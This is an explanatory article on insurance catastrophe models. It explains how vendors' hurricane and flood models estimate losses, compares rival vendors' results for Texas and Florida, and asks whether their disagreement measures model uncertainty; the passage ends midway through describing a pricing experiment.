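# Disagreement between rival catastrophe models as a measure of model uncertainty

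## How catastrophe models estimate losses and why rival models exist

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many thousands of possible disasters to estimate the probability distribution of losses for a given set of insured property. Insurers use these models for hurricanes, earthquakes, floods and other events too rare for ordinary claims statistics to be much help. Most insurers license their models from competing specialist firms, called vendors. Different vendors' models usually produce different loss estimates for the same buildings, and sometimes the differences are large.

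Does the size of the disagreement between vendors' models measure how much is unknown about the risk? The vendors might agree closely and all be wrong, or disagree for reasons that have little to do with ignorance.

### Why past losses are a poor guide

A motor insurer can price next year's accidents from last year's because there are so many of them, but hurricanes are too rare for that. The decade counts in the National Hurricane Center's *Number of hurricanes by Saffir-Simpson Category to strike the mainland U.S* add up to 309 strikes from 1851 to 2024. Of these, 98 were major hurricanes, meaning category 3 or higher on a five-step scale of wind strength, and only four since 1901 reached category 5. The count before 1901 is too low because few people lived on long stretches of the coast. The two seasons since 2024 have added only one strike. Columbia University's *Number of Hurricane Landfalls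 in Continental U.S. per Decade* shows no landfall in 2025, and WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) lists a single Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, which came ashore in Florida as a category 2.

Suppose an insurer must survive a 1-in-200 year, a year so bad that its chance is 0.5%. If that chance had held steady since 1851, there would be about a 41% probability that no such year had happened yet. Even if the record does contain one, that isn't enough to tell whether such years come once a century or once every five centuries. The problem is worse for any single stretch of coast. The philosopher Bradley (2024) points out in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that splitting the record by region leaves too few storms for a reliable statistical model.

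Past losses also reflect a coast that has since changed. Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $15.5 billion when it struck south of Miami in 1992. In Insurance Journal's *‘The Phones Started Ringing Right Away’* (2022), Karen Clark, who founded the first catastrophe modelling firm, estimated that the same storm would cost about $70 billion thirty years later. Cities have grown, building standards have changed, and the climate is changing too.

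### One hurricane through four stages

Because the historical record is short, modellers simulate storms instead of counting past losses. *Hazardous simulations* (Gray, 2021), a sociologist's history of the industry, describes the method Clark proposed in the 1980s. She took the main features of the recorded hurricanes (central pressure, radius of the strongest winds, forward speed, direction of track), drew values at random, and recombined them into tens of thousands of synthetic storms. Models then estimate the loss from each synthetic storm in four stages, which the following example applies to an invented storm and house.

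The first component of a catastrophe model is the event set, a catalogue of simulated years and the storms, if any, in each. Guin, head of research at the vendor Verisk, explains in *Understanding Uncertainty* that Verisk fits a probability distribution to each feature of the historical storms and samples from it to fill catalogues of 10,000 to 100,000 years. For example, in simulated year 4,217, a hurricane with a central pressure of 945 millibars might cross the Texas coast near Galveston, moving slowly north-west. The model can include this storm even if no real storm has had that combination of features.

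The length of these catalogues can mislead, because simulated events add no new observations. ARA's *HurLoss FactSheet 2026* (2026), from an engineering firm with its own hurricane model, reports 64,000 simulated events and a historical set of just over 200. The modellers derived all 64,000 from the historical storms and their own assumptions about how to extend that record.

In the second stage, the model estimates the hazard at each site. One formula gives the shape of the wind field around the storm's centre, and another gives how quickly rough ground slows the air. Together they give the peak gust at every insured address. At a wooden house a few miles inland, the peak gust is 120 miles an hour.

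A damage function, which is a curve relating wind speed to the share of a building's value lost, then converts the gust into damage. Models contain many of these curves for different kinds of construction. Moody's, which owns the vendor RMS, counts more than 2,800 in its hurricane model. Claims data alone cannot determine the curves, because severe damage is rare. According to Guin, Verisk also uses engineering analysis, surveys after disasters and the history of building codes. For the wooden house, worth $300,000, the curve gives average damage of 15%, or $45,000. The model also gives a distribution around that average, with some probability of no damage and some of total loss.

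The model applies the policy terms last. If the owner bears the first 2% of the house's value, a deductible of $6,000, the insurer pays roughly $39,000. The figure is rough because the model applies the deductible across the whole distribution of damage, so even a house with average damage below $6,000 costs the insurer something. Other terms matter as much. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association is a fund that insures coastal property. Its published model output, *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses*, leaves out storm surge, the flooding that a hurricane drives ashore, because the fund's policies do not cover it. It does include demand surge, the rise in repair costs when thousands of owners need repairs at the same time.

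The model repeats these steps for each building the insurer covers (292,858 in the Texas case) and adds up the results to get the loss from one storm.

Some accounts divide the stages differently. *Managing Physical Climate Risk* (Golnaraghi, Nunn and colleagues, 2018), a report for an insurance industry think tank, combines the event set and the site hazard into one component and treats the list of buildings as a separate one. The list matters because wrong construction details or replacement values can make the estimated loss badly wrong even when the meteorology is good.

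### From simulated years to an exceedance curve

With ten simulated years instead of 10,000, the remaining arithmetic fits in a small table. Suppose the insurer's yearly losses, in millions of dollars, come out as 0, 0, 5, 0, 120, 0, 20, 0, 600 and 55. Sorted from the worst, the years with losses look like this:

| Simulated year | Loss ($ million) | Years with at least this loss | Yearly probability | Return period |
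|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 600 | 1 in 10 | 10% | 10 years |
| 5 | 120 | 2 in 10 | 20% | 5 years |
| 10 | 55 | 3 in 10 | 30% | 3.3 years |
| 7 | 20 | 4 in 10 | 40% | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 5 | 5 in 10 | 50% | 2 years |

The exceedance curve plots each size of loss against the yearly probability of a loss at least that large. The return period is one divided by that probability. The average annual loss is the mean over all ten years, including those without losses, which is $800 million divided by ten, or $80 million. The probable maximum loss, or PML, is the loss at a return period the insurer chooses, and larger losses are possible despite the name. Here the 1-in-5 PML is $120 million and the 1-in-10 PML is $600 million.

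A single extreme year can greatly change the average annual loss without changing the PML. If year 9 had been ten times worse, the average would rise from $80 million to $620 million and the 1-in-5 PML would stay the same. If year 9 had been quiet, the average would fall to $20 million. This one rare year supplies three quarters of the average, which is why vendors simulate so many years. In a 10,000-year catalogue, the 1-in-1,000 loss depends on the ten worst years, and in a 100,000-year catalogue it depends on the worst hundred. Simulating more years reduces this sampling error but not other kinds of error.

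A loss curve can use each year's total loss (the aggregate basis, which the Texas fund publishes) or the loss from the year's largest single event (the occurrence basis). If year 10's $55 million came from one storm of $40 million and another of $15 million, the aggregate curve uses $55 million and the occurrence curve uses $40 million. Anyone comparing two vendors' figures has to check that both are on the same basis.

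Return periods can also be misleading. A 1-in-50 loss has a 2% chance of happening in any given year, including the year after it last happened, and about a 45% chance of happening at least once in thirty years.

Insurers put the curve to work directly. Bradley sets out the standard rule for capital:

Z = min { x : P(L > x) ≤ κ }

The insurer holds the smallest sum Z such that the year's losses L have at most a chosen probability κ of exceeding it. If κ is 0.5%, Z is the 1-in-200 PML. The lowest sensible price for a new contract is its expected loss plus the cost of the extra capital the insurer must hold for it. An error in the curve therefore affects both the reserves and the price.

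### Luck, ignorance and two sets of hurricane rates

Catastrophe modelers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance within a process, such as whether next year's worst hurricane hits Houston or an empty stretch of coast, and it remains even when the right model is known. In the RMS run for the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, the average annual loss is $413 million and the standard deviation is nearly four times that. Even with a perfect model, the fund's losses would be small in most years and at least ten times the average in one year in fifty.

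Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and better data or theory could reduce it. For example, modelers are uncertain about how much a warmer sea raises the number of hurricanes that reach land, and about how fast the wind weakens over suburbs. An exceedance curve shows how losses vary by chance, but not how uncertain modelers are about the curve itself.

The boundary between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest, as Guin admits, because what looks like chance may have a cause nobody has identified. Hurricane frequency is the best example. The National Hurricane Center counted 24 hurricanes that struck the United States in 1941–1950 and 12 in 1971–1980. Some researchers attribute such swings to a multi-decade cycle in the Atlantic. But the landfall record can be explained without one. The counts for the twelve decades from 1901 to 2020 have a mean of 17 and a variance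 of about 13, while random variation around a constant rate would produce a variance of about 17. Twelve counts are also far too few to rule out a cycle, and the argument for one is based on storms across the whole Atlantic, most of which never reach the United States.

Vendors respond by offering two sets of rates. Long-term rates average the whole historical record. Near-term rates, which some vendors call medium-term, reflect the conditions vendors expect now or over about the next five years. RMS made the near-term view its main one after the destructive seasons of 2004 and 2005. It based that view partly on how climate experts weighed the different drivers of hurricane activity. The first version, for 2006 to 2010, raised estimated hurricane risk on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts by 21–40%, as Gray recounts, and RMS's two main competitors released their own near-term versions within the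 year. Consumer groups objected strongly. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reported that RMS had withdrawn the forward-looking version from certification in Florida, where the standards called for a straight average since 1900.

For the Texas fund's buildings at the end of November 2025, switching from long-term to near-term rates raises the 1-in-50 PML by between 6% and 9%, depending on the vendor. Those totals include thunderstorm losses, so the effect on hurricane losses alone is probably somewhat larger. The difference between the long-term and near-term results reflects epistemic uncertainty within each vendor's own software, separate from any disagreement between vendors.

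### Hurricane Andrew and the vendors

Clark founded Applied Insurance Research, later AIR Worldwide, in 1987. At almost the same time, Hemant Shah and Weimin Dong started Risk Management Solutions (RMS) in California, which at first modeled earthquakes. Most insurers were not convinced that they needed either company.

Soon after Hurricane Andrew came ashore on 24 August 1992, Clark ran its data through the model and faxed an estimate of $13 billion to her thirty or so clients, most of them reinsurers (firms that insure insurers) in London. The costliest hurricane for insurers until then had been Hugo in 1989, at $4 billion, and Clark told Insurance Journal that one client bet her five pounds that Andrew would not pass $6 billion. Churney and Ma, writing for AIR itself, describe the $13 billion as the upper end of the estimate. Insured losses came to $15.5 billion. Eleven insurers in Florida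 went bankrupt, many of them because they had too little reinsurance, and the survivors began to buy models.

The estimate was impressive, but it was made after the storm had arrived, so it supported the later stages of the model, from wind to damage to claims. It provided no evidence about how often storms like Andrew occur, and every PML depends on that frequency.

The vendors have since changed owners and names. Clark sold AIR in 2002 to Insurance Services Office, now part of Verisk, and the model now carries Verisk's name. Moody's bought RMS in 2021 for about $2.0 billion (Insurance Journal, 2021). EQECAT, the third of the early firms, became part of CoreLogic, which renamed itself Cotality (2025). Clark founded another firm, Karen Clark & Company (KCC), in 2007. The insurance broker Aon has its own modelling arm, Impact Forecasting. Large reinsurers also build models in-house, and smaller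 specialists such as JBA and KatRisk concentrate on floods and storms.

Insurers use the models' output to set prices and decide how much reinsurance to buy, and reinsurers use it to price what they sell. Rating agencies and regulators use it to judge whether an insurer could pay its claims after a disaster. Investors use it to assess catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. Public funds also use it. Texas law requires the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association to have enough funding to cover at least a 1-in-50 year of losses, and its board used the output of four vendors' models, from RMS, Verisk, Impact Forecasting and Cotality, to set that amount for 2026.

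Four models remain in use because the evidence has not narrowed them to one. Aon, which supplied the Texas results, warns that calibration against actual losses rests on very sparse data. Bradley argues that rival models persist because the data are too thin to establish which causes drive hurricanes, or the exact form of the relationships between them. Guin, on the vendors' side, concedes that the same observations can support more than one credible view of the risk when modelers make different assumptions about processes that nobody can measure directly.

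Two researchers, Charles Watson and Mark Johnson, built 972 hurricane models by taking every combination of nine published methods for the wind field, four for surface friction, nine damage functions for wooden houses and three ways of generating storms. Each vendor makes its own choices about these components, checks them against whatever claims data it can get, and keeps the details proprietary. Two competent firms can start from the same 300 storms and produce different loss curves, and it would take many centuries of hurricanes to find out whose estimate of the 1-in-200 loss was better.

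## How far rival models differ and which parts cause the gap

Measuring the gap between vendors requires running the same buildings through each model, using the same date and loss basis. Insurers that do this seldom publish the results, but the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association does, which makes it the best public case. The losses below are for its buildings at the end of November 2025, in millions of dollars, using long-term hurricane rates and the aggregate basis.

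| | RMS | Verisk | Impact Forecasting | Cotality | Highest ÷ lowest | Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | 374 | 465 | 323 | 296 | 1.57 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1-in-50 | 3,864 | 4,653 | 3,351 | 3,242 | 1.44 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 1-in-100 | 6,332 | 7,746 | 5,390 | 5,396 | 1.44 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1-in-1,000 | 20,220 | 21,895 | 15,452 | 13,939 | 1.57 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

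The last three columns are different measures of the spread. For estimates x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄ and sample standard deviation s, they are:

- highest ÷ lowest = max(x) / min(x)
- coefficient of variation = s / x̄
- standard deviation of logs = the sample standard deviation of ln x₁, …, ln xₙ

In the 1-in-100 row, the mean is $6,216 million and s is $1,112 million, so the coefficient of variation is 0.18. The ratio is the easiest measure to understand but also the easiest to distort, because it depends on only two models and adding another model can never reduce it. On the log measure, an estimate of twice the typical figure is as far out as an estimate of half that figure. This suits catastrophe models because their stages multiply, so a wind field that doubles the damage doubles the loss.

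Much of the Texas spread comes from one vendor, Verisk, to which the fund's board gave no weight in 2025. Without Verisk, the 1-in-100 ratio falls from 1.44 to 1.17 and the log measure from 0.17 to 0.09. Four values are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Even if the vendors were random draws from a normal population of possible models, which they are not, a 95% interval for that population's log standard deviation would run from about 0.10 to 0.64.

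The gap looks bigger in probabilities than in dollars. Verisk's 1-in-100 loss is $7.7 billion, and interpolating along Cotality's curve puts a loss of that size at about 1 in 200. The models' losses differ by 44% at the same probability, but a $7.7 billion loss is about twice as likely in Verisk's model as in Cotality's.

### The far tail

The fund's published table stops at 1 in 1,000. In *2026 Funding*, its chief actuary, Murphy (2025), gave a board committee figures from Aon that go out to 1 in 10,000. These come from the same model versions, run on the buildings of a year earlier, and are again in millions of dollars with long-term rates.

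| | RMS | Verisk | Impact Forecasting | Cotality | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-100 | 5,839 | 7,210 | 4,963 | 5,035 | 1.45 |
| 1-in-1,000 | 18,405 | 20,138 | 14,151 | 12,838 | 1.57 |
| 1-in-5,000 | 28,809 | 27,141 | 25,700 | 18,380 | 1.57 |
| 1-in-10,000 | 33,618 | 27,160 | 31,111 | 20,377 | 1.65 |

The ratio grows and the ranking changes. Verisk is highest at 1 in 1,000 and third of four at 1 in 10,000.

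Some of that reversal probably comes from the small number of simulated years behind Verisk's most extreme losses, rather than from how the models treat hurricanes. Between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000, the Verisk loss rises by $19 million, while the RMS loss rises by almost $5 billion. Aon also lists the average loss in the years at or beyond each threshold, a measure called tail value at risk. For Verisk at 1 in 10,000, this average equals the threshold itself, so the catalogue contains no worse year. The numbers are consistent with a catalogue of exactly 10,000 simulated years, in which the 1-in-10,000 loss is the largest annual loss and the 1-in-5,000 loss is the second largest. Two simulated years are very little evidence of how large the worst losses could be.

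Tail averages are steadier because they use more simulated years, and they show the same change to a lesser degree. With near-term rates, Verisk's average beyond the 1-in-100 threshold is the highest of the four at $12.8 billion, compared with $11.3 billion for RMS. Beyond the 1-in-500 threshold, RMS is slightly higher than Verisk, at $21.1 billion compared with $20.6 billion. So RMS does seem to have a heavier extreme tail than Verisk, but the 1-in-10,000 row exaggerates the difference.

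### Inside the four models

Aon's slides for the committee also compare the models stage by stage, all with near-term rates. Aon replaced the vendors' names with letters, so readers cannot match a vendor's wind field to its loss in the tables above.

The models disagree from the first stage, the rate of landfalls. All four put more landfalls on the northern and central Texas coast than on the southern coast, but their rates differ substantially, both by region and for the whole state. Part of the difference arises because the vendors extend their event sets into Mexico by different amounts, to include storms that damage Texas without making landfall there, while the comparison counts only direct Texas landfalls.

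Winds differ by region too. Model A has the highest wind hazard on the northern coast and the lowest in South Texas, and Model D has the reverse. The widest gap of all is in how often a gust above 170 miles an hour strikes anywhere in the fund's counties:

| | Frequency of a gust above 170 mph | Share of average annual loss from those events |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 in 52 years | 31% |
| Model B | 1 in 134 years | 16% |
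| Model C | 1 in 61 years | 18% |
| Model D | 1 in 20 years | 46% |

The frequency of extreme wind is 6.7 times as high in Model D as in Model B. This ratio is better compared with the factor-of-two difference in the probability of a $7.7 billion loss than with the 1.44 ratio in losses, which compares dollars rather than frequencies. On that basis, the disagreement about extreme wind is more than three times as large as the disagreement about extreme loss.

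Location explains some of the difference. A gust counts the same over empty ranchland as over Galveston, and Model D's hazard is highest relative to the other models in South Texas, where the four southernmost counties hold about 4% of the fund's insured limits, compared with a third in Galveston County alone. A rough check is to apply the shares in the table to the fund's average annual losses. Whichever vendors the letters stand for, events with these gusts cost about two to four times as much per year in Model D as in Model B, although they happen 6.7 times as often. The average event of this kind therefore costs no more than about two thirds as much in Model D as in Model B.

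In at least one case, the damage stage offsets the wind stage. Extreme gusts are rarest in Model B, but it assigns the most damage to newer wooden houses at a given wind speed. Vendors check the output of the whole chain against claims, which may be why a model with milder winds has houses that are more easily damaged. Model C has the lowest damage curves except for newer houses, where Model A's are lowest.

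The models disagree less about older houses. Models A, B and D treat them similarly. Houses built before 1995 make up 55% of the fund's single-family exposure, and all four models attribute between 65% and 69% of the fund's hurricane losses to them. The share for houses built after 2008 ranges from 13% in Model A to 17% in Model B.

How quickly winds weaken inland explains little of the gap between the models. Severe winds fade faster away from the shore in Models A and C, but average losses per dollar insured fall with distance at a similar rate in all four models. A house within half a mile of the coast has losses 30% to 40% higher than one four or five miles inland. The models differ more in how wide an area a storm damages. A hurricane that comes ashore in Galveston County also causes losses in neighbouring Brazoria County 62% of the time in one model and 84% in another. Those two counties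 hold more than half of the fund's exposure, so a wider damage area adds directly to the large losses.

The 125-year historical record does not resolve the models' nearly sevenfold disagreement over wind frequency. Aon estimates that two or three hurricanes produced 170 mph gusts in Texas between 1900 and 2024, or one every 42 to 63 years. This favours Models A and C, but only weakly. At a constant rate, Model D would produce three or fewer such storms in 125 years about 13% of the time, and Model B would produce two or more about 24% of the time. The models also use near-term rates here, which should be somewhat above the historical average.

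### Holding the storms fixed

Running a known storm through two models removes frequency from the comparison, so the gap comes from the wind field and the damage calculation. Murphy's papers include a rerun of the 1900 Galveston hurricane over the fund's buildings as of November 2024. Verisk's model estimates a loss of about $9.9 billion, 50% more than the $6.6 billion from RMS's model. For the same buildings, the two models differ by about 25% at the 1-in-100 level, and by more than that for Hurricanes Ike and Harvey. Between these two vendors, the wind and damage stages alone can produce more disagreement than appears in the final loss curves.

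Florida offers a cleaner test because its hurricane commission has vendors run their models on the same set of insured homes. *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2014), a set of Casualty Actuarial Society seminar slides, lists two average annual losses for each model, one from rerunning only the historical storms and one from the full simulated catalogue with long-term rates.

| | Historical storms only ($ billion) | Full catalogue ($ billion) | Full ÷ historical |
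|---|---|---|---|
| RMS | 2.67 | 3.47 | 1.30 |
| AIR (now Verisk) | 2.84 | 3.62 | 1.27 |
| EQECAT (now Cotality) | 3.26 | 3.99 | 1.22 |
| ARA | 4.13 | 5.28 | 1.28 |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

Nearly all of the gap between the models' average losses was already present when they were run on historical storms. Switching to simulated storms raised every model's average loss by between 22% and 30%, so the simulated catalogues added almost nothing to the disagreement. The vendors disagreed mainly about what the past storms would cost today. However, catalogues that agree on the average can still differ a good deal on the 1-in-1,000 loss.

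Frequency could cause a large gap if modellers stopped basing it on the same record. Dietz and Niehörster (2020), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, used 15 models of hurricane activity, built by feeding the output of global climate models into finer-scale models of the Atlantic. Each supplied event rates to the same simplified RMS loss model, which covered about five million Florida homes, so only the event rates differed. The 1-in-200 losses had a coefficient of variation of 0.16, about the same as for the four complete vendor models in Texas. The premium an insurer would need, which they set at the expected loss plus 10% of the 1-in-200 capital, ranged from $8.8 billion to $16.3 billion. One model, based on sea surface temperature alone, accounts for much of the top of that range.

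Their second case kept the hazard fixed and applied six damage functions to 3,000 low-income homes in Dominica. The highest premium was three times the lowest. But the six functions describe houses of different quality, from unprotected to fully retrofitted, so the result measures how much the premium can vary when the insurer lacks data on how well the houses were built. Rival experts assessing the same house would presumably differ by less.

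### Gaps within one vendor's software

Some apparent disagreement between vendors comes from differences in settings or versions. Switching all four Texas models to near-term rates raises their 1-in-100 losses by 7% to 10% but barely changes the ratio between vendors, from 1.44 to 1.46. Comparing Verisk's near-term figure with Impact Forecasting's long-term figure gives a ratio of 1.58, which a reader might wrongly attribute entirely to the choice of vendor.

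The name "near-term" also covers several different calculations. According to Murphy's papers, Verisk and Cotality use historical landfall rates from years when the sea was warmer than average, though each firm chooses which years count as warm. RMS combines 13 statistical forecasting models into a view of the next five years. Impact Forecasting adjusts its baseline storms for climate trends up to the present, using research from Columbia University.

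The choice of rates mattered more a decade ago. In slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, near-term rates raised average annual loss by 14% in AIR's model, 24% in version 9 of RMS's model and 40% in version 11. The slides don't describe the portfolio, so it isn't safe to compare these figures directly with those for Texas, but 40% is close to the whole gap between vendors in Texas today.

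Model updates can change the spread just as much. Murphy's papers give losses for the buildings of November 2024 under both the old and the updated models. The updates raised Verisk's average annual loss by 11% and cut Cotality's by 7%, which widened the ratio of highest to lowest from 1.31 to 1.57. The 1-in-100 ratio stayed at 1.45. Verisk's main change was to its thunderstorm model, which covers hail, tornadoes and strong winds. These storms cause frequent, moderate losses rather than rare, enormous ones. So the widest ratio in the upper rows of the first table, the one for average annual loss, is due in good part to the thunderstorm update and very little to disagreement about hurricanes.

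### Florida from 1996 to 2014

The three leading vendors' central estimates of a 1-in-250 Florida hurricane loss differed by only about 17%, with EQECAT at $100 billion, AIR at $94 billion and RMS at $86 billion. Dietz and Niehörster cite a range of $54 billion to $151 billion for this loss and mention that the vendors disagreed on both the mean and the range. The ends of the cited range are the limits of EQECAT's 95% interval, so they don't show a threefold gap between vendors. They come from *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Mao, 2014), which took them from the vendors' submissions to the Florida commission.

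The vendors disagreed far more about the uncertainty of their estimates than about the estimates themselves. AIR's interval ran from $90 billion to $100 billion, a tenth of the width of EQECAT's, and excluded both competitors' central estimates. RMS's ran from $65 billion to $110 billion. The Casualty Actuarial Society slides show the same pattern in 1-in-100 losses for Florida homes, with a fourth model included. The central estimates ranged from $48 billion (RMS) to $62 billion (ARA), a ratio of 1.31, while the widths of the intervals ranged from about $4 billion (AIR) to $103 billion (ARA). Intervals that differ more than twentyfold in width for the same homes are very unlikely to measure the same uncertainty. AIR's may cover only a few sources of error.

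An earlier Florida comparison shows a wider gap. Hayes (2011), in *Cat Modeling Uncertainty*, cites 1999 work by John Major on four models run on the commission's 1996 sample data set. Their 1-in-100 losses were $31 million, $38 million, $40 million and $57 million. The ratio of highest to lowest is 1.84, the coefficient of variation 0.27 and the log measure 0.25, all well above the Texas values. Without the highest model, the ratio falls to 1.29.

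In Business Insurance's *computer models offer insurers more data on risk* (1997), Kollar, who used the models, hoped that "perhaps they will converge and come up with similar results." Results in Florida partly converged, from 1.84 in 1996 to 1.31 in the later submissions, if those figures are comparable. The two exercises used different buildings and may not have included the same four vendors. Models that agree on a statewide total can also disagree about where in the state the losses fall. Hayes shows three models that roughly match on the total loss from one event but divide it among states, and among the counties of a single state, in clearly different proportions. An insurer with all its houses in two counties would face a larger gap than the total suggests.

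Even the 1996 gap is small compared with some estimates of the error in a single model. In 1999 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated that a national insurer's true 1-in-100 loss could be from 50% to 230% of the modelled figure. Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* (2011) repeats the estimate, gives the band a 68% chance of containing the true value, and adds that better models have since narrowed it. The original band corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.76 in the log of the loss, more than four times the spread of the Texas models at the same return period. Hayes reports a similar 1999 result from David Miller, who used a parametric bootstrap, drawing many artificial records from a fitted distribution and re-estimating the loss from each. Miller's 90% band ran from 50% to 250% of the central estimate.

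### Flood

Commercial flood models are newer than commercial hurricane models, and their outputs can differ much more. Dusseau (2026) compared seven flood models. Five produced similar damage estimates for Florida, while the estimate from Karen Clark & Company was about 13 times lower. Across the United States, estimates from First Street, a climate-risk data firm, were roughly twice as high as the others.

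In the Florida result, the highest estimate is about 13 times the lowest, but this ratio does not show how the six models are spread. Five of them agree and one is far below, yet the ratio would be the same if all six were scattered evenly across the range. A user would want to treat those two cases very differently. A single model so far below the others may cover different floods or different losses, and Dusseau concludes that methods vary significantly from one modeller to another.

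Three of the seven models, from Verisk, KatRisk and RMS, help to set prices for the federal National Flood Insurance Program. Dusseau found that these three came within 4% of the programme's historical claims. Insurers have no comparable claims data for a 1-in-100 flood year, so the match is evidence only about ordinary losses. The three models could still differ widely, or all be wrong, about extreme losses.

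## The case for reading the spread as a measure of uncertainty

Competent teams working from the evidence about hurricane losses reach substantially different estimates, even after regulators have checked their work. If the evidence were enough to settle the answer, their estimates would be roughly the same. People who treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty therefore conclude that the answer is still uncertain, and that the range of estimates gives some idea of how uncertain it is.

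Florida provides the best example. In *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, the Federal Reserve economist Heitfield (2026) compared seven hurricane models that the state's commission had approved. In 2021, the coefficient of variation of their average annual losses was 0.31 in a typical ZIP code and ranged from 0.15 to 0.62 across ZIP codes. The coefficient for the whole Texas portfolio is 0.20. Heitfield attributes the differences mainly to the vendors' assumptions and judgments, since they had substantially the same data and all seven models start from the same federal database of Atlantic storm tracks. For example, some vendors give less weight to older storms because they think the climate has changed.

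Similar disagreements exist inside one vendor's software. The philosophers Roussos, Bradley and Frigg reconstruct the 13 statistical models behind RMS's near-term hurricane rates in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*. Some of these models treat the quiet 1970s and 1980s as the low phase of a natural Atlantic cycle that could return. Others attribute the quiet to airborne particles, mostly volcanic, that cooled the sea. The second group allows no chance of a return to the quiet phase, so it predicts more landfalls. The two explanations are incompatible, and the choice between them affects the price of insurance.

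An average hides disagreement between models. Suppose two models put the yearly probability of a disaster at 0.9% and 1.1%, and two others put it at 0.2% and 1.8%. Both pairs average 1%, so an insurer that uses only the average will make the same decision in both cases. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg argue that the spread is information about the state of knowledge, and that a decision-maker with a lot at stake may reasonably want to act on it. Insurers told them that they already do so informally, by multiplying the average probability by a factor greater than one, which managers choose without any principled method.

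The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argued in 2011 that insurers should use several models in most cases, if not all. It reasoned that vendors interpret the historical record differently and have different data on damage and building sites, so a second model effectively adds data. Vendors also choose different mathematical forms, leave out different influences and simulate storms differently, and the broker argued that independent mistakes of these kinds partly cancel out.

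The argument for averaging models relies on the same assumption as reading the spread as uncertainty. If the models' errors are independent, the errors that cancel in the average are the ones that show up in the spread. The average of four such models would have half the standard error of a single model. For the Texas 1-in-100 loss, the standard error of the average would be $556 million, or 9% of the $6.2 billion average.

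Canadian Underwriter's *Insurers should use multi-model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty* (2011) reports a range for the true loss from the broker Guy Carpenter: 60% to 190% of a single model's estimate nationally, and 25% to 430% locally. In the broker's illustration, combining two models narrows the range only slightly. Guy Carpenter considered the short historical record, which every vendor depends on, the main source of uncertainty. If that is right, the spread between models reflects the uncertainty from modellers' choices but misses much of the uncertainty from having so few storms on record.

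### Splitting the variance

The usual way to combine luck and disagreement is the law of total variance. Suppose an insurer gives model m a weight w_m, with the weights adding up to one. In model m, the year's loss L has mean μ_m and variance σ_m², and μ̄ is the weighted average of the means. Then:

Var(L) = Σ w_m σ_m² + Σ w_m (μ_m − μ̄)²

The first sum is the average variance within the models, which represents the randomness that would remain if the insurer knew which model was right. The second sum is the variance between the models' means, which people read as epistemic uncertainty.

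For example, an insurer might cover 1,000 houses and owe $100,000 for each one damaged. Model A gives every house a 0.5% chance of damage this year, and Model B gives every house 2%. The insurer weights the models equally, and damage to one house does not affect the chance of damage to another.

| | Expected claims | Variance of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5.0 |
| Model B | 20 | 19.6 |
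| Average within the models | | 12.3 |
| Between the models' means | | 56.3 |
| Total | 12.5 | 68.5 |

The standard deviation is 8.3 claims, or about $830,000. It would be 3.5 claims if the insurer knew that the probability was 1.25%. Disagreement between the models accounts for 82% of the variance.

With ten houses instead of 1,000, disagreement between the models would account for only 4% of the variance. The variance within the models grows in proportion to the number of houses, while the variance between them grows with its square. An insurer can therefore reduce the relative effect of luck by covering more houses, but that doesn't reduce the relative effect of a mistaken probability that applies to all of them. Dietz and Niehörster cite a related result from Berger and Kunreuther (1994), that a risk-averse insurer that maximises expected utility has reason to charge extra for an uncertain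 probability only if the uncertainty makes the risks in its portfolio more correlated.

One hurricane damages many houses at once, so random variation in losses does not average out across the portfolio. In the RMS run for Texas, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is nearly four times the mean. If that ratio holds for all four models, the differences between their average annual losses account for only about 0.2% of the variance in next year's loss.

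Despite that tiny share, the disagreement still matters to the Texas fund, whose board needs to know the size of a 1-in-50 or 1-in-100 loss. A PML already accounts for year-to-year luck, so the spread between the vendors' PMLs comes entirely from disagreement about the risk, apart from simulation error and differences in what the models cover.

The formula holds for any set of models and weights, but reading its second term, the variance between models, as a measure of ignorance requires further assumptions. One is that every model is a serious candidate. The outlying Florida flood estimate, for example, would add a great deal to that variance even if it differed from the others only because the models cover different floods.

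In *Uncertainty in Catastrophe Models*, also written for Guy Carpenter, Franco (2014) says that models quite often differ by several factors, and that it takes research to work out how much of this is epistemic. Modellers first have to establish which parameter values are scientifically plausible and how likely each one is. This is hard for wind damage, because wind models cover dozens of countries and make assumptions about hundreds of building types, with relatively little research to check them against.

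The set of models must also cover the plausible answers. If the true chance of damage in the example were 4%, no weighted average of Models A and B could equal it. An error shared by both models would not appear in the variance between them.

Finally, the weights need a justification, because they affect the variance between the models. Giving Model A a weight of 90% cuts that variance from 56.3 to 20.3, although neither model has changed. Equal weights are not neutral either, because they favour ideas that the modellers built more versions of. If RMS weighted its 13 models equally and then added four more based on volcanic cooling, the volcanic explanation would gain weight without any new evidence.

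### What insurers charge when experts disagree

Economists call a situation ambiguous when a decision-maker cannot trust any single probability distribution. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) tested whether insurers charge more when a risk is ambiguous. They asked 80 insurance professionals in the United States, nearly two thirds of them actuaries, to price cover for 1,000 houses, each facing a possible $100,000 claim.

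Two modelling firms supplied the probabilities. In one version, both firms put the yearly chance of damage at 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the conflict version, one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%. Each participant saw all three versions, with a different hazard in each (flood, hurricane or house fire), and was asked for a pure premium, which leaves out expenses and the cost of capital.

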